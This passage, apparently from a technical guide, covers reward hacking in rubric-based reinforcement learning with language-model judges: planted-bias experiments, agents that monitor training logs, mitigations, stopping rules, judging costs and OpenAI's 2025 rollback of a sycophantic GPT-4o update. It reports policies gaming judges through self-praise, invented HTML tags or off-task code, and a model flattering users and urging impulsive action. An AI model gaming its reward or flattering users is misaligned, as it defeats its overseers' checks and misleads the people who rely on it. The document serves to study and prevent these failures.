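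This is a prediction, not a finding. Yue and Vance studied brief answers that were usually clearly right or wrong, and policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in smaller models. They also looked for a similar pattern in 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful open-ended requests from ten categories. The judges' rejections of good answers were not concentrated in any category, so Yue and Vance did not train a policy on these requests.

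Short factual answers therefore show how a policy can turn a judge's uneven errors into a general rule, but not how often judges make such errors in legal work. A contract-review team could find out by having its judge score lawyer-approved comments and comparing the scores by clause type. If approved comments on one type of clause consistently score lower, the team should correct the judge before training and check after training how many faults in those clauses the policy still reports.

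## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during a run

Checking a judge before training reduces the risk of reward hacking but does not remove it, so developers also have to watch for it during the run. Warning signs are hard to test on ordinary runs because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began or how good the answers really were. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem with CHERRL ("Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL"), in which they added a known bias to a judge and recorded how much of each reward came from it.

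### A judge with a known bias

In CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric from 0 to 1, and another checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main runs). The policy trains on the biased score. The average gap between the two scores at step $t$, over $N$ answers, is

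$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(J_{\text{biased},i} - J_{\text{clean},i}\right)$$

Suppose the policy writes five answers to a prompt and one of them praises itself:

| Answer | Clean score | Praises itself | Biased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | No | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | No | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | Yes | 1.1 |
| D | 0.5 | No | 0.5 |
| E | 0.3 | No | 0.3 |

The clean scores average 0.6 and the biased scores 0.7, so the gap is 0.1. With a bonus of 0.5, the gap is always half the share of answers that earn the bonus. Answer C's clean score equals the clean average, so GRPO would give it an advantage of 0 with the clean judge. With the bonus, its advantage is 1.26, the highest in the group.

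Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking by combining this gap with the share of top-scoring answers that show the feature. They smooth both measures over five steps and find the first step at which both reach their thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 combinations, pairing gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They take the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset and use the earliest and latest as a range. By the time the gap reaches these thresholds, 16% to 24% of all answers already receive the bonus, so the trick must have appeared earlier.

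The clean judge is also a language model and may have its own biases. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

### When hacking began

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of prompts with detailed instructions. They tested four biases on each dataset: a bonus for particular words, friendly closing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

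| Dataset and bonus | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The policy never exploited the bonus for friendly closings on VerInstruct or for the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that it produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, and that it might have exploited the bonus in longer runs.

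The odds ratio helps explain the order. It compares the odds of the feature appearing in good answers (clean score above 0.5) with the odds in other answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For self-praise the ratio was 0.53, so the odds that an answer praised itself were about half as high among good answers as among the rest. A feature that often accompanies good answers spreads even without a bonus, as Egashira and colleagues found with rare triggers.

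The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but it is based on only six runs. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is, which Lyu and colleagues include in their exposure formula. Onset also depends on the size of the bonus. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset for particular words on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70.

Tricks seem to spread faster after their onset when the policy can perform them easily. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to show each feature, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the fixed format. The fixed format was also the only trick that spread slowly. Its share rose from 20% to 30% over about 140 steps, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

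### The damage

The next table compares the trained policies on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and on HealthBench.

| Training | IFBench, after VerInstruct | HealthBench, after HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for fixed format | 27.3 | no hacking |
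| Bonus for friendly closing | no hacking | 43.2 |

Self-praise did the most damage on both tests, although it appeared last. A pilot run of 300 steps would have missed it.

Two of the hacked HealthBench policies still scored above the untrained model. A developer who compared them only with that model would have seen a small improvement and not known that hacking had prevented most of the possible gain. Scores on a general benchmark could also be misleading. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained with the clean judge.

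### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find the onset from training logs. It receives each answer's step, prompt, score and rubric, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It can read samples, count phrases and run its own Python code. It usually compares early and late answers, guesses the trick, and then searches the steps in between to find when the trick began to spread.

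Using Qwen3.5-plus, the agent detected hacking in all six runs. In five of them, its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference onset. In the fixed-format run, the estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range. The agent's errors totaled 120 steps, while those of Claude Code, a general coding agent, totaled 269 to 420 across the three Claude models it ran on. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed the hacking in three runs.

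The agent's false-alarm rate is unknown because all six runs it was tested on contained hacking. Wang and colleagues report no results for the agent on the two runs without hacking or on the runs with the clean judge. False alarms are plausible because some detectors reacted to harmless changes. For example, Claude Code running Claude Haiku flagged growing answer length and dated the start of self-praise on HealthBench 302 steps too early.

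The agent also worked on complete logs after training had ended. During a live run it couldn't compare answers with later ones, so it would probably detect the problem later. Its descriptions were less reliable than its dates. It described one bonus for particular words as a growth in length, although it cited the right phrase, "feel free", as evidence. Developers should therefore read the answers themselves after an alert rather than rely on the agent's description.

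### Restraining the policy's updates

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit hacking, but it failed at every weight in the runs by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different restraint. They argue that a hacked answer often sits on a narrow peak, where its high score depends on a detail such as odd formatting and similar answers score much lower. Their method steers training away from such peaks by maximising

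$$J - \gamma \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, and its gradient $\nabla J$ is large when small changes to the policy's weights have a large effect on $J$. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on large gradients. The program calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which way to move the weights to make the gradient smaller. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty lets the policy move far from the starting model.

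Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on grade-school math with Qwen2.5 policies. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems the policies solved.

| Restraint | 0.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rules | 1.5B policy, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
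| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. When the judge supplied the reward, the gradient penalty worked much better than the KL penalty. But both policies did better still with a rule-based reward and no penalty, so the gradient penalty did not make up for a weak judge.

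The penalty adds little time when most of each step goes to generating answers. In a related experiment, updates took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generation took 7.4 seconds.

The mathematical argument behind the method assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete. The policy could also converge on a broad region of answers that the judge wrongly rewards, where the gradient is small. Ackermann and colleagues did not see this happen, but they warn that the penalty could encourage hacking in that case. Their judge experiments used small models on problems with known answers, so it is unclear how well the method would work for contract reviews or essays.

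### Dropping criteria at random

Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. All rollouts for a prompt were scored on the same criteria, which kept their scores comparable.

They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. In the medical run with the full rubric and an 8-billion-parameter policy, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores for policies of this size.

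| Test and training rubric | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak. A developer who trained with the full rubric and kept the best checkpoint would have done about as well as, or better than, one who dropped criteria and trained to the end. Dropping criteria is therefore most useful when a developer can't afford frequent checks by a stronger judge. It can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. Claude also graded with rubrics, so the experiment would not have revealed every omission.

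### Revising rubrics during training

New criteria can close a loophole after the policy finds it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turn the differences into extra criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The DR Tulu system, described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, adds rules against hacks as they appear.

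Reward hacks can be hard to tell from genuine improvements. *CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) gives the judge a good answer for comparison, written by GPT-4.1 with access to the rubric. At each step, the judge compares this answer with the policy's highest-scoring rollout for the prompt. If the rollout has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a ban on the trick. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality into a sharper criterion.

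In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric only required the answer to be a script, and the policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a criterion that the script must be for a broadcast and not a computer program. An answer that violates a criterion like this gets zero reward, regardless of its other scores. The method worked less well when a violation only lowered the average, because the policy could compensate with higher scores on other criteria.

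Li and colleagues tracked how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4.1's on 300 held-out prompts. With fixed rubrics, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With revised rubrics, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three runs, and the policy kept improving on a separate instruction-following benchmark. But the runs ended at step 300, an earlier step than the one at which self-praise appeared in CHERRL, and no people rated the final answers.

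Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about hacking when it had a good answer, but with only 65.3% when it did not. This may also explain why the earlier method did poorly when Li and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark, where it scored 80.4%, compared with 83.3% for fixed rubrics. Mistakes matter because a wrong ban gives good answers a reward of zero.

Revising the rubric during training is also slow. A new criterion takes effect only when its prompt comes up again, which was about 94 steps later in these runs, and revision made each step 41% longer. *RubricArmor* (2026) revises the rubric before training by having language models write bad answers that score well and then repair the rubric. Its rubrics gave the best training results in 13 of 15 settings. However, repairs made in advance cover only the exploits that those models find.

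### What to log

A developer who does not know the judge's bias can't calculate CHERRL's gap. Several other records can reveal the same kind of divergence.

**Developers should plot scores for each group of criteria separately**, because a rising total can hide a fall in part of the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on its being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of the content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the correctness and fault criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

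**Answer length.** In the science run by Yang and colleagues with the full rubric, every answer from late in training reached the length limit. Length is easy to track, and when it grows, someone should read the answers. Growth doesn't prove hacking, since a fuller answer may be better.

**Judge errors.** To focus on what training had changed, Mahmoud and colleagues checked only the criteria that the judge had begun to mark as met since the previous checkpoint. If the judge newly accepts 200 criteria and stronger models reject 80 of them, the error rate is 40%, or higher if the rejected criteria carry more weight. The errors fell into three groups of similar size: the answer met only part of a criterion, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated, or the answer covered a related topic instead of the required point.

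**A second measure on held-out prompts** can be a stronger judge, as in the runs by Yang and colleagues, or an independent test. Whether its score rises or falls during the run matters more than how far it is from the training judge's score, because a stricter judge gives lower scores even when nothing is wrong.

People should read and compare answers to the same prompts from early, middle and late checkpoints. If they notice a suspicious pattern, they can count how often it appears at each checkpoint, then read more answers from the steps where it becomes more common. In an early trial, a version of CHERRL's agent compared mainly the first and last checkpoints and dated the start of reward hacking to step 631 instead of step 116. Regrading saved answers with a stricter prompt, as in *OPD Before RL*, also helps.

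**The size of the gradient** rose as hacking began in the unrestrained runs by Ackermann and colleagues. Recording it takes almost no extra effort, but it would not reveal hacking in a region where the gradient is small.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

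$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\right]$$

$\Delta$ is averaged over tokens. As it rises towards zero, the policy does more of what the rubric asks without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ and the score from a panel of three stronger judges peaked within 100 steps of each other. But $\Delta$ can't reveal a fault in the rubric. With the stronger training judge, $\Delta$ kept improving until the end of the run, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

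### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

The training judge's score is a poor guide to when to stop. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it always peaked at or near the last checkpoint. With the weaker judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. In a run like this, OpenAI's rule of keeping the checkpoints with the highest validation reward might discard every checkpoint from before the decline.

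A fixed step limit is not reliable either. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the onset of hacking in coding tasks varied substantially even between repeated runs with the same settings. Its simulator, trained on a handful of smaller runs, predicted the median onset for new settings with an error of 11.3%. These predictions could help a developer choose safer settings and decide when to check most often, but hacking may start earlier than the median in any single run.

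A better rule uses the second measure, and the developer should write it down before training. For example, the developer could evaluate every 20 steps and pause if the second score stays at least 3 points below its best for three evaluations in a row. Requiring three prevents one unlucky result from pausing the run. The test set must be large enough to detect such a fall. If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, 400 prompts give a standard error of 1.5 points, so a 3-point fall is two standard errors, just large enough to distinguish from noise. The developer should also pause if people reading the answers find the model using a trick to raise its score, even if every score is rising, because two judges can share a weakness.

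To choose a checkpoint, the developer can average the second score over neighbouring evaluations, then have people compare the best two or three candidates without knowing which is which. Picking the single highest score favours lucky results. If 30 equally good checkpoints each had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average. The chosen checkpoint therefore still needs a final run on the untouched test set.

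If the developer repairs the judge and wants to continue training, the new run should start from a checkpoint well before the measured onset. In CHERRL, about a fifth of the answers already earned the bonus by the measured onset, and a policy that has learned a trick may keep using it if the repaired judge still sometimes rewards it. Restarting from the original model is safer but requires repeating the whole run.

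## What judging costs in computation

Repeating a run means generating every rollout and every verdict again. The judge's share of the compute depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. With short answers, that share can be a few per cent, but a judge that reads whole contracts or reasons at length can use as much compute as training the policy, or more.

### One training step in OpenAI's log

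OpenAI's guide includes a log of step 10 in a 20-step run with GPT-4o as the judge. The log does not list the number of answers, but it can be calculated from the totals and averages. The judge read 120,741 tokens, an average of 241 per answer, so it scored 501 answers. The policy wrote an average of 3,376.00196 tokens per answer, and 510 is the smallest number of answers for which this average gives a whole number of tokens. Nine answers therefore went unscored. The average rewards in the log are consistent with the service giving each of these nine a reward of −1, far below the average of 0.45 for the scored answers.

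The policy wrote about 1.72 million tokens in this step, nearly all of them reasoning. The judge read and wrote about 190,000, or one for every nine the policy wrote. The log also records how long each part of the step took.

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers | 227 | 31% |
| Updating the weights | 402 | 55% |
| Validation | 102 | 14% |
| Whole step | 732 | 100% |

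A verdict took 2.7 seconds on average. Running 501 verdicts one at a time would have taken 22 minutes, almost twice as long as the whole step, so the service must have run many at once. OpenAI notes that this overlap makes it hard to tell how much delay a judge adds.

Under OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, developers pay $100 per hour of core training, plus the normal price for the judge's tokens. The logged step would cost about $20 in training time, and 20 such steps about $406. At the prices OpenAI listed in September 2026 for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-priced model, the judge's tokens would add $0.94 per step, less than 5% of the total. A slow judge also increases the training charge, because the hourly rate still applies while training waits for verdicts. OpenAI warns that a reasoning judge may take ten times as long as a non-reasoning one.

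### Half the hardware for a reasoning judge

The judge took a much larger share of the computation in the experiments at Meta and Yale. Liu and colleagues trained each policy on four machines with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, and ran the reasoning judge on four more. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or six minutes per step, and used about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. The policies answered without reasoning first, so the judge could easily write more than the policy did. Computing demands also limited the size of the judges, to at most 8 billion parameters for reasoning judges and 14 billion for non-reasoning ones.

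Training the judge took additional computation. In the first stage, a reasoning judge learned to copy the standard judge in two or three passes through the data, each taking about 10 hours on eight GPUs. The second stage, reinforcement learning, took 20 to 40 hours on 32 GPUs. The two stages together used roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours, most of them in the second. The second stage mainly reduced the share of badly formatted outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%, so a developer with less compute might get much of the same benefit by retrying the failed verdicts.

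A small judge of this kind can still save money. The large standard judge scored about 164,000 answers to create the training data, while a full policy run produced at least 1.2 million rollouts. Scoring every rollout with the large judge would have required at least seven times as many verdicts from it. The small judge can also be reused for several runs.

### The cost of comparing pairs

A group of $G$ answers contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of pairwise verdicts grows with the square of the group size.

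| Answers per group | Pointwise verdicts | Pairwise verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 7.5 |

With groups of eight, Liu and colleagues found that pairwise training took about six times as long on the same hardware. At that rate, 1,200 steps would take 30 days instead of five. The number of pairs alone does not explain the increase, but a pairwise judge also has to read two answers each time. Judging every pair in both orders, a common precaution against judges that favour one position, would double the number of comparisons from 28 to 56.

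Comparing each rollout with one fixed answer takes less computation, only eight verdicts per group. But each rollout can only win or lose, so rollouts often tie with one another, especially if the fixed answer is much better or worse than the policy's.

### Judge calls in the contract project

AWS's contract project used a batch size of 64, eight rollouts per prompt and 516 steps. The judge scored all the comments in an answer together, so each rollout needed one call. The total number of calls depends on whether the batch size counts rollouts or prompts. AWS's developer guide defines it as "total samples per optimizer step", which suggests 64 rollouts per step and 33,024 calls. But the guide's section on choosing prompts by difficulty treats it as the number of prompts. With 64 prompts per step, the run would have needed 264,192 calls.

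AWS's post does not settle the question, since it refers to "4–8 rollouts per training sample", where a sample is clearly a prompt. Fireworks uses a third definition and counts the batch in tokens, so a batch of 64,000 tokens holds eight sequences of 8,000. Developers should therefore count the judge calls in a few trial steps before estimating a budget. Both totals for the contract run are minimums, because they leave out retries, validation and rollouts that became too old to use after scoring.

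### Concurrency and timeouts

The contract project called its judge from AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. By default, Lambda stops a program after three seconds, which is too short for most judges, so AWS raised the limit to the maximum of 15 minutes. The longer limit allows for slow calls and retries, but AWS still advises that a reward function should finish within seconds.

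AWS also let up to 100 copies of the program run at once, and kept some ready to avoid start-up delays. With $N$ verdicts of $L$ seconds each and $c$ running at once, scoring takes about $NL/c$ seconds. If a verdict takes 20 seconds, 512 verdicts take nearly three hours one at a time, but about two minutes with 100 running at once.

However, each copy of the program can handle many answers. The sample settings in AWS's guide send 128 answers to each copy, and AWS's published code starts a separate judge call for every answer. If the contract project used the same setting, one copy could score 64 rollouts and four could score 512. That may be why AWS says 100 copies were sufficient but left room to cut costs. The provider's usage limit on the judge model may matter more. If the judge reads 20,000 tokens per review, 512 reviews use more than 10 million tokens per step, and the provider may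 refuse some of the calls.

The published code also waits for every verdict before it returns any, so one stuck call can delay the other 127 scores. If the program reaches its time limit, all 128 are lost. Developers can avoid this by giving each judge call its own, much shorter time limit. Retries need limits too. In its advice on tools for AI agents, Microsoft (2026) warns that slow calls can set off a "retry storm", in which repeated requests slow the service further.

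### Estimating the bill

The cost of judging is the number of verdicts multiplied by the cost of each:

$$C = (P \times G + V)\,(t_{\text{in}}\,c_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}\,c_{\text{out}})$$

Here $P$ is the number of prompts over the whole run, counting repeats, $G$ is the number of rollouts per prompt, and $V$ is the number of validation answers. The judge reads $t_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $t_{\text{out}}$ tokens per verdict, including any reasoning, at prices of $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ per token. If the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, as in HealthBench, the number of calls is multiplied by the number of criteria.

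On OpenAI's September price list, the most expensive main model costs 100 times as much per token as the cheapest. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive, costs $10 and $50. The table shows what judging would cost at these prices for the run in OpenAI's log and for both readings of the contract project. The contract figures are based on the assumption that the judge reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per review, with 100 validation answers at each of 16 checkpoints.

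| Run | Verdicts | Cost with Luna | Cost with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's log, 20 steps | 10,420 | $1 | $97 |
| Contracts, 64 rollouts per step | 34,624 | $87 | $8,656 |
| Contracts, 512 rollouts per step | 265,792 | $664 | $66,448 |

For short answers, even the expensive judge costs much less than the $406 of training time. For contracts, the choice of judge could determine whether the project is affordable. These figures assume the same token counts for both models, but models differ in how many tokens they produce. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for instance, reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A trial on a few hundred answers gives a better estimate than the price list alone.

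### Making each verdict cheaper

**Using a smaller judge.** Microsoft recommends starting with its cheapest judge, GPT-4.1-nano, moving to GPT-4.1-mini once the rubric is stable, and keeping GPT-4.1 for complex rubrics or final use. This makes early experiments cheaper, but each change of judge changes the errors that the policy can exploit, so the developer has to validate and audit the new judge as a new reward. Smaller judges within a family tend to be easier to hack, and a judge trained to imitate a larger one can inherit its weaknesses.

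**Shortening the judge's reasoning** is one of the few savings whose effect on training researchers have measured. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges that Liu and colleagues trained, medium effort used 80% fewer reasoning tokens than high effort, and low effort used 96% fewer. At Astra's output price, the reasoning for 1,000 verdicts would cost $49 at high effort, $10 at medium and $2 at low. However, medium effort produced worse policies, and low effort led to more severe hacking.

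**Caching the shared part of the prompt makes judging cheaper.** Eight rollouts for one contract need eight judge prompts that differ only in the policy's comments. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, usually if it comes at the start of the prompt. OpenAI discounts the input price of cached text by 90% on its GPT-6 models, after a first use that costs 25% more than normal. The discount is 95% for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

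If 18,000 of the 20,000 tokens in each contract prompt are the same for all eight rollouts, judging the group with Astra costs $2.00 without caching and $0.91 with it. Caching should not affect the scores, because the judge still reads the same text. But the developer may have to move the instructions and documents ahead of the policy's answer, and should validate the judge again after doing so. Sending one call first may also help, since eight simultaneous calls may all start before the shared text is in the cache. Caching saves little on short prompts, and the judge in OpenAI's log used no cached tokens.

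### Asking for fewer verdicts

Rule checks run before the judge save a judge call for every answer they reject, but they risk rejecting good answers. Microsoft recommends rules as the default because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible than a judge. The share of calls saved equals the share of answers that fail the checks, so it shrinks as the policy learns. AWS's final contract model always produced valid JSON, so by then a format check would have saved no calls.

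Verdicts on prompts that are too easy or too hard are also mostly wasted, because the responses to such a prompt tend to get equal scores, which give no advantages. AWS offers an option in which the policy predicts its own success rate on a pool of prompts, by default eight times as many as training needs. Training then uses the prompts with predicted rates closest to 50%, and the rest need no rollouts or verdicts. AWS suggests this for datasets of at least 5,000 prompts but gives no measured saving. The predictions take longer as prompts grow, and AWS does not support the option above 32,768 tokens, which would exclude some long contracts. If the judge rejects nearly every right answer in some category, those questions will also look too hard and may drop out of training unnoticed.

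### Reducing the waiting time

Asynchronous training overlaps sampling with weight updates, which shortens the run but doesn't reduce the number of verdicts. In OpenAI's log, sampling and weight updates together took 629 seconds. With perfect overlap, they would have taken 402 seconds, or 36% less. But overlapping them requires separate hardware for each. AWS's sample settings, for example, assign two of four machines to generating answers. Outdated rollouts can also make training less stable.

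Validating less often also saves time. The validation in OpenAI's log covered only 20 answers but took 102 seconds, which costs $2.82 at the hourly rate. Validating after every fifth step instead of every step would save about $45 of the $406. Using fewer validation answers would probably save much less, because most of the time seems to be spent waiting for the longest answers to finish. But with fewer validations, the developer notices a decline later and has fewer earlier versions to return to, because OpenAI's service creates a checkpoint each time it validates. Pausing the job also creates a checkpoint.

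### Pilot runs and spending caps

A pilot run is the cheapest protection against a faulty setup. AWS recommends starting with 100 to 200 examples, and Microsoft recommends 10 to 100. To estimate a budget, the developer can use the pilot to measure the calls per step, the tokens per verdict and the share of calls that fail. The pilot can also reveal a broken reward before the developer pays for hundreds of steps. But a good pilot does not show that a longer run is safe, since some reward hacks appear only after hundreds of steps.

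A spending cap limits the loss if the estimate is wrong. Microsoft Foundry, an AI platform, automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when training and grading have cost $5,000, according to its documentation. The developer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job, but a resumed job has no further limit. At Astra's prices, judging contract reviews would use up $5,000 after 20,000 verdicts, which is about 312 steps at 64 rollouts per step or 39 steps at 512. The pause depends only on cost, so the latest checkpoint may be worse than an earlier one.

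Developers who pause or cancel a job on OpenAI's service pay for the work done up to that point. OpenAI does not charge for work lost through its own errors. In one of its examples, a job fails after three hours of training, an hour after its last checkpoint, and the developer pays for two hours.

### The cost of using the trained model

Training can also make each answer more expensive. OpenAI charges $16 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned o4-mini, compared with $10 for the much newer GPT-6 Sol. In OpenAI's medical project, training added about 1,400 reasoning tokens per question, which would cost about 2.2 cents at the fine-tuned o4-mini price. After about 18,000 questions, the extra reasoning would cost as much as a $400 training run. Before paying for training, a developer should check whether a newer model can do the task without it.

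## Release, monitoring and rollback

The contract and medical projects ended with test scores, but a model can score well in tests and still behave badly with real users. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

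This case is mainly about the checks before a release and how a model trained on a faulty reward can pass them. It is not only about language-model judges, because the rewards for this update included user feedback.

### The rewards behind the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. These rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published principles for its models' behaviour), and whether users like them. OpenAI does not specify which of these scores come from a language model.

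OpenAI's April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

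A new reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward for each answer is a weighted average of its two scores.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

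Above a weight of 0.4, training favours the flattering answer. Two changes that each leave the honest answer slightly ahead can together put it behind, so testing each change separately is not enough.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports testing these explanations with a training run that left out the new reward.

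### Good results and a few doubts

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good metrics. It released the GPT-4o update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

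The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also supplied one of the training rewards. The test could show that new users rated the new version higher, but not that higher ratings meant better answers. AWS and OpenAI's medical project had a similar problem when they evaluated their models with judges close or identical to the ones used in training. The A/B test also tracked usage patterns and which answers users preferred, but users who enjoy flattery may favour the sycophantic version on those measures too.

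A team can turn a tester's vague doubt into a measurement. If testers find a model too agreeable, the team could write 200 prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan and count how often the old and new versions each endorse it. A rise from 20% to 35% would be more than three standard errors, and the test might take a day or two.

### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI's account gives the dates of the release and the rollback.

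| Date in 2025 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | Starts returning to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because this was quick and was meant to reduce much of the harm until the previous version was back. OpenAI says the full rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable.

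ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the release reached all of them before OpenAI had studied the first weekend's use. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem sooner, since the A/B test was itself a small release and its results had looked good.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

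### A reward that favoured goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a less harmful fault that lasted much longer. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

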